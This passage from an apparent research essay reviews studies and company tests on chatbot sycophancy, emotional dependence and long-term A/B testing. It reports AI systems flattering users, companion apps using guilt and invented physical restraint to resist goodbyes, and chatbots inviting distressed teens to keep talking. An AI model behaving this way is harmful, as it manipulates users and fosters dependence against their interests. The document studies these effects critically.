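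### Sycophantic advice and the wish to return

Sycophancy has clearer effects than warmth on how people judge their own behavior. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the system prompt told the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

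People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers about 9% higher. They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher, or 13%.

In another of the experiments, a friendlier writing style did not change how right people thought they were, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound more formal would probably not fix its advice.

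Despite the paper's title, the experiments didn't measure dependence. They asked people whether they would use the chatbot again, which doesn't show that people would actually use it, let alone depend on it. The comparison was with a chatbot that told people they were wrong, so some of the 13% difference may come from people avoiding criticism rather than seeking flattery. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

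Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot in a three-week trial. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

People usually prefer to take a personal problem to friends and family rather than to a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one, and by the end people using the sycophantic version were nearly as likely to turn to the chatbot as to friends and family. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. Sycophancy therefore seems to increase deference, at least in what people say they would do.

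The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social life, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for the neutral group. This effect and the shift in advice-seeking are each about 0.2 standard deviations. With effects of that size, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would have a less healthy score than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if sycophancy had no effect.

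Several feared harms did not appear. People who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others, and felt about as well understood by them, as people who used the neutral one. They did not become less intellectually humble. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that people's feelings about their relationships had changed, but not how much time they spent with others. Three weeks may be too short for those feelings to affect time spent together.

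In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to. If a company used this vote to pick a single style for all its users, it would give everyone the sycophantic chatbot, including the 45.4% who preferred a neutral or challenging one.

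### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Some traits increase use even though people dislike them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user, exchange a few messages with each of six apps, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app.

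Five of the six apps used manipulative tactics when users said goodbye, and these tactics were of six types. Some replies made the user feel guilty or hinted that they would miss something by leaving, while others pressed them with questions or ignored the goodbye. In some, the character described physically holding the user back.

The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity after they said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by as much as 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more likely to say they would stop using the app.

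Chai's continuation label would reward these tactics even if the user's next messages were angry, while a thumbs-down or a month-long retention test might penalize them. The experiments measured a few extra minutes in a single chat, so they show that resisting goodbyes prolongs use, but not that it creates dependence.

### Help that leaves people less able

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested whether AI help affects what people can do without it. In the trial, nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practiced math problems in class and then took an exam on the same material without any help. Some classes practiced with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some with only their books and notes.

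Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI during practice, but 17% lower on the exam. Many had simply asked the chatbot for the answers. They did not think they had learned less, so a company would not have detected the problem from their satisfaction.

The tutor version gave hints instead of complete solutions. In practice, students who used it scored 127% higher than the no-AI group, and on the exam they scored about the same as that group, so changing how the chatbot helped removed most of the harm. Part of the tutor's advantage in practice came from information the researchers gave it, including the correct solutions and common mistakes. The ordinary chatbot, without that information, often got the problems wrong.

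The students were learning something new, so the trial shows that complete answers can prevent people from gaining a skill. It doesn't show that complete answers erode skills people already have. It also can't show which chatbot people would choose, because the researchers assigned the chatbots by class. A student with homework due in ten minutes might well prefer the one that gives the answer.

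## Long experiments that detect habit before a full release

In the Turkish trial, the researchers took the chatbot away and set an exam, which showed what the students had failed to learn. A company's A/B test usually ends while people are still using the version under test, so it can't show what habits that version leaves behind. Companies that sell advertising or run social feeds have developed longer experiments that can detect these habits. An AI company could adapt them to test a new version on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone.

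### What a short A/B test misses

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments on such platforms typically last three days to three months, although the companies mostly care about results over a quarter or a year. *SERM* (2026), a paper on a model that judges the relevance of search results, treats a 0.036% gain in 14-day retention as a sign of long-term engagement.

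Many effects take longer than 14 days to develop. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a company will see about 15% of it on day 7 and just under half on day 28.

Early reactions can also mislead. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's MSN home page, where a button that opened the Mail app replaced one that led to Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the gain shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected Outlook.com and were confused. Microsoft stopped the test midway to spare its users. A model trained on the first days' clicks would have learned to favor designs that confuse people.

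Sometimes an effect even reverses. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed that lacked some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. After two years, they were less active. A company that tested for only a month would have dropped the rules.

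Such reversals seem to be rare. When Netflix reviewed 200 A/B tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft researchers once looked for an experiment whose statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. But Sigerson and colleagues note that there is little systematic public evidence, and that companies tend to end tests early when the effects are large.

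Short tests can also undervalue a good change. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people stop asking a chatbot for things it does badly. If a new model can do those things, its users need time to find out.

Running a test longer with the measures companies already track could make the problem of dependence worse. A longer test can reveal the harm from clickbait because people eventually tire of it and leave, but people who come to depend on a chatbot keep returning, so a candidate that creates dependence might look better on day 60 than on day 7. A useful test has to separate the habit from the product's immediate appeal, then check whether people want the habit.

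### How Google measured what users had learned

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether poor ads teach people to ignore ads, an effect it called ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the team measured this.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a search results page normally has four ads and people click 2% of the ads they see, which gives 8 clicks per 100 searches. A test group gets five ads per page. On the first day, people in the group still click 2% of the ads, which gives 10 clicks, so the extra ad looks profitable. Three months later, they have learned to skip ads and click only 1.5%, which gives 7.5 clicks, fewer than before the change.

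Google couldn't find the learned effect by comparing the first day with the last. Seasons and other updates also changed how people responded to the extra ad, which could easily hide the smaller effect of learning. The team found it practically impossible to correct for these changes with statistical models, so it changed the experiment.

After the treatment period, Google gave both groups the same version again:

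learned effect = (test group's result on the old version) − (control group's result on the old version)

In the example, everyone now sees four ads. The control group makes 8 clicks per 100 searches and the former test group makes 6. The pages are the same, so the gap of two clicks must come from what people learned during the previous three months. Google also gave both groups the same version before the treatment, to check that they behaved alike.

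This post-exposure comparison can't be made until the treatment ends, which can take months. Google therefore added a way to track the learning as it happened. Each day it drew a new random set of users from a large pool that nearly always got four ads, and showed them five for that day only. These newly exposed users would make 10 clicks per 100 searches, compared with 7.5 for people who had seen five ads for three months. Both groups see the same kind of page on the same day, so the gap again measures learning.

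Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in the browser, and some colleagues asked whether the results might only reflect peculiarities of browsers that keep cookies for a long time. Hohnhold and colleagues replied that ad quality reliably predicted how people's behavior would change, which such a peculiarity wouldn't explain. The daily design is also hard to use in practice because it needs a very large pool of users and substantial changes to a company's testing system. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, companies usually reserve it for a few experiments where they already suspect that users are learning.

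Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, which was higher after better ads and lower after worse ones. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that both users and the business benefited.

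Google had a financial reason to look for ads blindness, because it earns nothing from people who ignore ads. An AI company that ran the same experiment and found that people kept using its chatbot more might consider this a good result.

### Separating habit from a loss of control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) treats addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using a product today makes people want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. The two can occur separately. For example, someone who reads the news every morning and is glad of it has a habit but no self-control problem.

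In the spring of 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, they paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the apps 56 minutes less per day than the control group, a 39% reduction. They still used them 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks. Because these reductions outlasted the payments, they reflect a change in habit.

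To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Using it was optional and unpaid. The tool reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% of the group kept limits that constrained them until the final weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they were content with their screen time.

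Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes less per day, a drop of 31%. This is higher than the 22 minutes measured in the experiment because an extra hour today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to prices, so the 22 minutes is the firmer result. Both figures come from volunteers studied at the start of the coronavirus pandemic.

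Participants varied widely around the average. In a 2026 policy brief with the same main title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%.

The researchers studied the apps as they were, so they couldn't tell how much of the excess came from ranking, notifications or friends. A company has to vary a feature to attribute a habit to it.

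### Fewer notifications and long-term holdouts

Facebook ran an experiment on notifications for more than a year. One group received only the notifications that Facebook considered relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues report that this group spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, the change had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. A short test would have favored sending more notifications and leaving the tabloid-style videos where they were.

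The notification test is good evidence that a company can show restraint without losing users, but weaker evidence about dependence. People may have spent more time on Facebook because they had learned that its notifications were worth opening, or because they had formed a stronger habit.

Companies can also test the combined effect of many changes with a long-term holdout group, a random set of users kept on an old version or without some feature while everyone else gets the updates. Facebook uses such groups to measure the total effect of thousands of experiments, as Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*. From 2013 it kept some users without ads in their feeds. Researchers later compared how much users with and without ads valued the service and found no significant difference, according to *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

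*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have kept groups of users on mostly chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less likely to return, and the differences lasted for months or years. This suggests that the extra use Guess and colleagues measured over three months isn't just a reaction to novelty.

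A holdout could reveal the slow drift described at the start, but not which release caused it. People kept on an old chatbot would also miss safety fixes. The company could give them the urgent ones, but each fix would make the old version less useful for comparison.

### A 42-day test for a chatbot

Suppose a company has two equally accurate candidate models, P and Q, and Q is warmer. It randomly assigns some users to P and others to Q for 28 days, then moves both groups to the old model for 14 days. Both groups averaged 10 minutes of use a day before the test. The results below are invented.

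| Average minutes per day | Days 1–28 | Days 29–42, everyone on the old model |
|---|---|---|
| People who had P | 10 | 10 |
| People who had Q | 13 | 11 |
| Difference | 3 | 1 |

During the first 28 days, the three-minute difference comes from both Q's appeal and any habit Q has created. Once everyone is using the old model, Q's appeal no longer contributes directly, so the remaining one-minute difference comes from something people learned or got used to. The company should also check whether this difference is shrinking, because it matters less if it disappears by day 42 than if it persists.

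The comparison can miss strong attachment. People who loved Q may find the old model cold and use it less, or move to another company's chatbot, as some GPT-4o users did when they built their own copies. Leftover use could then be zero or negative among the most attached users. The company would have to ask users about other chatbots as well as check its own logs.

Google's daily design would avoid taking Q away from anyone who had grown used to it. But people would notice if their chatbot had a new personality for a day, though they barely notice a fifth ad. Their surprise would make it hard to tell what the users with longer exposure had learned.

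Even a lasting increase in use doesn't prove harm. Perhaps Q was better at encouraging people to try new things, and they discovered that a chatbot could explain their tax forms. They would keep using the old model for this and be better off. To tell this apart from dependence, the company needs to measure more than use.

It could start by asking people how much they would ideally have used the chatbot over the past two weeks, as Allcott and colleagues did for phones. It could also offer everyone an optional daily limit and see whether Q's users set more limits and kept to them. A limit is more convincing than a survey answer because the person agrees to restrict their own use. But both measures depend on people knowing they have a problem. In the phone experiment, the control group underestimated its future use by about 4% even after a reminder of its recent use.

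Testing people without the chatbot can reveal losses of ability that they don't notice. The company could have participants do a short task on their own before the experiment and again at the end, such as fixing a small program or working through a decision and giving their reasons. It could also wait until day 42 to ask about advice people followed in the second week, since some of Claude's users regretted messages only after sending them.

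Contact with other people is worth measuring even for a chatbot that people use mainly for work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and had 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The study found no detectable change in the two-week group's working time or mood.

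The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the ban ended, at 0.16 standard deviations. It was larger for people with older accounts but did not vary with daily time spent on AI.

These effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. Those in the two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, though adjusting for this gave similar estimates.

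The trial also shows the value of checking self-reported use against logs. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups' use did not differ significantly. Some people may have wrongly believed they had broken a habit.

The company could add a similar group that gives up AI to its own test, in case P and Q displace friends equally.

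The company should decide before the test which results would block Q, because its staff may be tempted to explain away other results once a candidate has won on retention, as HH did. If Q's users spend an extra minute a day on the old model, are happy with that, do as well unaided and see their friends as often, the company could reasonably release Q. If many of them want to cut down and can't, it should hold Q back even if the average leftover use is tiny.

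### How many people the test needs

Rare effects require very large tests. Suppose that 0.15% of users normally show signs of emotional reliance, about the share in whom OpenAI has estimated possible signs of heightened attachment, and that a candidate raises this to 0.20%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two rates (0.00175) and d is their difference (0.0005). The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Each group therefore needs about 112,000 people. The company would expect about 168 cases in one group and 224 in the other, so its conclusion would depend on a difference of 56 cases.

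Classifier errors make this harder. Suppose the company's classifier catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Nearly half the people it flags in the first group would then be false positives. The measured rates would be about 0.22% and 0.26%, and the company would need about 240,000 people per group.

The company could use far fewer people if it measured dependence on a scale and compared averages. Detecting a change of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group. But this wouldn't work for harm concentrated in a few people. If a candidate increased dependence by two standard deviations in 0.05% of users and affected nobody else, the average would move by only 0.001 standard deviations, and the company would need about 16 million people per group to detect it.

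Recruiting people who already use the chatbot heavily might be better. If signs of reliance were ten times as common among them, and the candidate raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.0%, about 11,000 people per group would be enough to detect the increase. A harmful candidate would also be most likely to hurt these users.

### Cost, delay and dropouts

Even two groups of 240,000 would be less than 0.05% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, but a companion app with 300,000 users couldn't run a test that large. Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 to each person who completed all their surveys, and at that rate, surveying two groups of 112,000 would add about $5 million to the cost. A company would more likely run classifiers on everyone and survey a few thousand people.

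The delay may be a bigger drawback. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so a 42-day test could have fitted between them. But most users would have received each update, including any improvements in accuracy or safety, six weeks later, and a rival could have released its own model in the meantime.

To deal with the delay, Google used its long studies, most of which lasted about three months, to build a model that predicts lasting effects from short-term measures. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that ad relevance and the quality of the pages the ads led to were the important predictors. An AI company that had run a dozen 42-day tests might likewise find an early sign of later dependence, such as a rise in late-night conversations during the first week.

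Such a shortcut can stop working once a company starts optimizing for it. One expert at the workshop on long-term evaluation gave the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 had always predicted engagement on day 60. If the platform began sending notifications every seven days, day-7 engagement would rise but day-60 engagement would not. Predictors also tend to work only for the kind of change they were learned from, so one learned from changes in tone might fail for a new memory feature. The company would still need some full-length tests to check the predictor.

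People who drop out can distort the result of any long test. Suppose half of Q's users hate it and quit, while the rest use it for 16 minutes a day. If the company averages only the people who stay, Q gets 16 minutes a day to P's 10. If it counts those who quit as zero, Q's average falls to 8 minutes, below P's. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, warn that a change can look good at first and neutral later, yet leave a company worse off because of the users it lost.

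A company can record zero minutes of use for people who leave, but it can't fill in their loneliness or skill the same way. Someone who stops answering surveys may have recovered from a bad habit or may be doing badly, so the company would have to contact some of those who left. Careful design can also reduce dropout, as it did in the phone experiment. The researchers held back most of the payment until the end and, just before the treatments began, asked people to leave then or commit to finishing. Of the 2,053 people who reached the start of the treatments, 1,938 completed the 12-week study.

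### Consent to a suspect trait

Companies often run A/B tests without asking each user for consent. This is easier to defend for a new button than for a chatbot that the company suspects of making people dependent. In the example above, the test would produce about 56 additional cases of emotional reliance among the 112,000 people using the candidate. Releasing it to a billion users without a test could produce 500,000. Testing does less harm if the company would otherwise release the candidate untested, but that doesn't entitle the company to put people at risk without their knowledge.

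Asking for consent can bias the results. If the company tells people it suspects Q of being addictive, some will watch their own use more closely and the most worried won't take part. Allcott and colleagues kept their research question out of the recruitment ads for this reason, though people still had to consent to the study. A company could tell participants it was comparing chatbots for their effects on habits and well-being, describe the possible risks, and wait until the end to reveal which version they had used. It could exclude minors and people in crisis, but it would then learn less about some of those most at risk.

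Participants should be able to leave at any time, and the company should set a level of harm at which it will stop the test. Returning people to the old model can be painful. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when their AI companion's personality changed. Warning people about the date of the switch would be kinder, but it could change how they behave beforehand.

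A company can avoid some of these problems by testing a reduction in the suspect trait. It could randomly give some users a version that flatters them less or does less to prolong conversations, and leave the rest on the current version, much as Facebook did with notifications. Nobody would get more of the trait than they already had. This works for traits in a released product, but it can't screen a trait that is new in a candidate version.

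### What AI companies have reported

No AI company appears to have published a post-exposure comparison or a long-term holdout for a chatbot, though some may run them privately. Of the tests companies have described, Meta's for its character models lasted a week, and Chai followed new users for 30 days but reported only retention and conversation length. Sigerson and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, Google or Netflix, say only that chatbots may pose the same kind of problem as feeds and search engines.

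The closest published work is a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that an ethics board approved it. But the researchers didn't compare candidates for release or move everyone to the same version afterward to see which effects remained. The trial was also much too small to detect a rare harm. If 0.15% of its 981 participants had shown signs of emotional reliance, that would have been one or two people.

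## Release tests for emotional reliance at AI companies

A 42-day test would delay most releases, and OpenAI uses a faster check. Since October 2025, it has tested its models for emotional reliance by grading their replies in difficult conversations. These tests can catch a chatbot that tells a lonely user it is the only friend they need, but they can't show whether people come to depend on it. OpenAI has released at least two models that scored lower on them than the models they replaced, and the system cards for those releases don't give a minimum score.

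### How OpenAI grades a reply

In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests. The addendum compared the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with an October 3 update. One new test checked whether replies broke the company's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same day, describes a worrying case as one in which someone seems exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

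This is narrower than dependence in general, because it leaves out people who hand over their decisions or lose a skill without becoming attached.

The test uses more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), such test conversations are typically very long and include poor replies from past models. The candidate model writes the next reply, and another language model checks whether it breaks policy. The score is the share of replies that comply.

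For example, a user might have spent 50 messages telling ChatGPT that nobody else understands them, while an older model agreed. A new model would fail the test if it also agreed, and pass if it was kind but asked about the sister the user had mentioned. The older model's replies make the test harder because chatbots tend to continue in the style of the conversation so far, as Meta's did with emojis.

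OpenAI also published an example of the behavior it wants. In it, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people give them, and tells them they deserve connection with others. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better than talking to people.

A counselor might ask the same question, since the answer could reveal what the user finds hard about other people. But the question also keeps the conversation going, so Chai's continuation label would have rewarded it. A test that counted invitations to keep talking might fail the reply that OpenAI presents as a good example.

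### Three estimates of one update

The August version scored 0.507 on the reliance test and the October version scored 0.976, so failures fell from about 49% of replies to 2%. OpenAI also measured the improvement in two other ways:

| Method | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of hard conversations | August GPT-5 | 95% |
| Estimate from real ChatGPT conversations | August GPT-5 | about 80% |
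| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with a different model, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. Still, it is a reason not to treat 0.976 as nearly perfect.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the October work. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, while others rated replies or advised OpenAI on its approach. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Given that much disagreement, a score of 0.976 mostly measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's written guides, and other clinicians might have wanted different guides.

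The automated grader could also miss the same problems as the chatbot. If both models have learned that a good reply mentions friends and family, the grader may pass any reply that does so, even one that mentions them in a single line and then talks like the user's best friend for three paragraphs. Clinicians are more likely to notice this, but they can't read every reply from every candidate model.

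### How many users seem attached

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened attachment, but it didn't say which week or weeks it had measured. If the flagged users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would show these signs. If they sent five times as many, it would be about one in 25. A reviewer who read a few messages from such a person might therefore see nothing unusual.

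The estimate could be much too high or much too low. OpenAI warns that it may change materially, and that finding most of the rare cases means accepting some false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the published figure. But the classifier would also miss users whose messages don't show their dependence, such as someone who can't get through an evening without ChatGPT but only asks it about recipes.

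A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. It could reflect a small group with a lasting problem, or different people each week, which would mean that many more people are affected over a year, but each of them briefly. OpenAI says its later measurements may not be comparable with these, so it may be hard to tell whether the problem is growing.

### Testing conversations as they unfold

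By August 2026 OpenAI also had a test in which a simulated user, designed to be realistic but adversarial, reacts to each of the chatbot's replies. The grader checks all of the chatbot's messages instead of only the last one. The test can catch a chatbot that responds well at first but gives in after the user has pleaded with it for a while.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update that month, gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The share of replies that complied with the reliance policy was 96.1%, compared with 98.9% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, so the share that broke the policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%.

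In long conversations, the difference matters more. The chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation with n replies, if each reply fails independently with probability f, is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 20 replies, this is about 20% with the June model and 55% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. The test also uses deliberately hard cases, so these rates are far higher than ordinary users would see.

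OpenAI didn't count the drop as statistically significant, but about 240 independent replies from each model would have been enough to make a drop this large significant at the usual 5% threshold. So the test must have been small, or replies within the same conversation must have been strongly correlated. Either way, the test could miss a large change in the behavior it measures.

Even this test covers only one conversation at a time. If someone talked to ChatGPT every night for a year and it told them each time to call a friend, every reply would pass, even if they never called one.

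### Whether a low score stops a release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Its next major release, 16 days later, shows how much the new test affected the decision to launch.

GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 on the reliance test, compared with 0.986 for the October model it replaced, so its failure rate was about four times as high. Early A/B tests also pointed to a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway, said it was investigating, and committed to improving the model's behavior. Complaints about the loss of GPT-4o's warmth had helped shape GPT-5.1. The lower score fits the concern that a warmer model encourages reliance, but a single result can't show that warmth caused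 the drop.

GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning model released alongside it, scored 0.785, slightly below its predecessor's 0.812. If OpenAI had a pass mark for this test that applied to both models, it can't have been higher than 0.785. But in the A/B tests, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor on reliance, with high statistical confidence. This gave OpenAI some reason to release the model, since the A/B tests measured real conversations and the offline test uses something close to worst-case ones.

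Scores also can't be compared from one card to the next. OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 0.507 in October 2025 and 0.688 in November. It says its graders, policies and test sets change over time. These changes would make a fixed pass mark hard to apply, though OpenAI could still require each candidate to do at least as well as the current model on the same version of the test.

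OpenAI doesn't seem to have such a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on the self-harm version of the unfolding test, significantly worse than the June model's 0.967. OpenAI released it because online experiments had shown no increase in undesired replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

This resembles the decision in April 2025, when good A/B results outweighed testers' doubts. It is easier to defend because these online experiments tested for harmful replies, not just replies that users liked. But A/B tests are weak at finding rare harms, as OpenAI noted when it released GPT-5.1. Suppose each version handles a million messages. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 300 would show heightened attachment. If the old model answered 3% of these badly and the new one 6%, the company would expect 9 bad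 replies from the old model and 18 from the new one, and it couldn't confidently rule out chance. So finding no increase in such an experiment is only mildly reassuring.

The tests seem to influence what OpenAI fixes. On the unfolding test, GPT-5.5 Instant's score for reliance rose from 0.965 originally to 0.988 with its May update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in reliance, mental health and self-harm.

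OpenAI has firmer rules for other risks than for emotional reliance. It measures biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities against set thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decision. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations it calls "blocking", which it runs before staff can use such models widely. It has not described a comparable threshold for emotional reliance or named anyone who can stop a release because of it.

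Other companies' published research is only partly comparable. Meta reported no measure of dependence for its character models. The reliance ratings in Anthropic's study of Claude come closer to measuring dependence than a check of whether replies follow policy, but they require conversations with real users, so they can't replace a test before release.

### Outside tests of chatbots for teenagers

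Outside groups can use a published standard to run their own tests. Common Sense Media (2025) worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and called all four fundamentally unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. They found that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*). About three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. Both claims could be right, because OpenAI's figure covered requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, while the outside groups tested whether chatbots recognized a range of mental health conditions.

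On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and settings for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The company said the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers can also choose a voice to match their "vibe". Before testing the product, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a warm, customizable voice might affect a teenager emotionally regardless of what the chatbot said about itself.

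The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August. It ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all, and published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Three psychiatrists decided in advance that replies to 201 of the 390 mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the teenager to a specific professional, pointed to a general medical resource, or encouraged them to tell a trusted adult.

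Only the first three counted as a resource. A reply such as "please talk to your mom tonight" would get credit for mentioning an adult but still count as a missed referral. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made. It also scored below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms the institute treats as red lines. The institute rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

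The findings on engagement are more relevant to dependence. ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says that the teen version had mostly stopped asking the follow-up questions that keep people talking, but still invited them to stay in other ways, even in crises. A company that tracked only follow-up questions would have recorded an improvement.

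The homework results also suggest a risk to skills, because students in the Turkish trial who practiced with a chatbot that gave complete answers did worse on the exam. When a tester asked ChatGPT to do an assignment with Study mode off, it usually suggested the mode, which tutors students with hints. But it completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. With Study mode on, a pop-up often offered the option "Show me the answer". The testers had set out to get the answers, so these results don't show how often real students would.

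OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work. Its most specific objection was about alerts to parents. Testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account had received an alert. OpenAI told the Youth AI Safety Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and updated its help page to say so. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its conclusion.

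OpenAI's objection probably explains some of the missing alerts, but it has little to do with the missed referrals or the homework. The institute acknowledges other limits to its assessment. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences. The institute didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. Its testers were posing as teenagers, so the assessment shows what ChatGPT says to someone in trouble but can't show whether any teenager came to depend on it.

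OpenAI has not published a passing score for its reliance tests, whereas the institute set a public one at 95%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on OpenAI's reliance test for users under 18, which would fall short of 95%, although OpenAI chose especially hard cases, and it and the institute measured different things.

### Keeping a test independent of training

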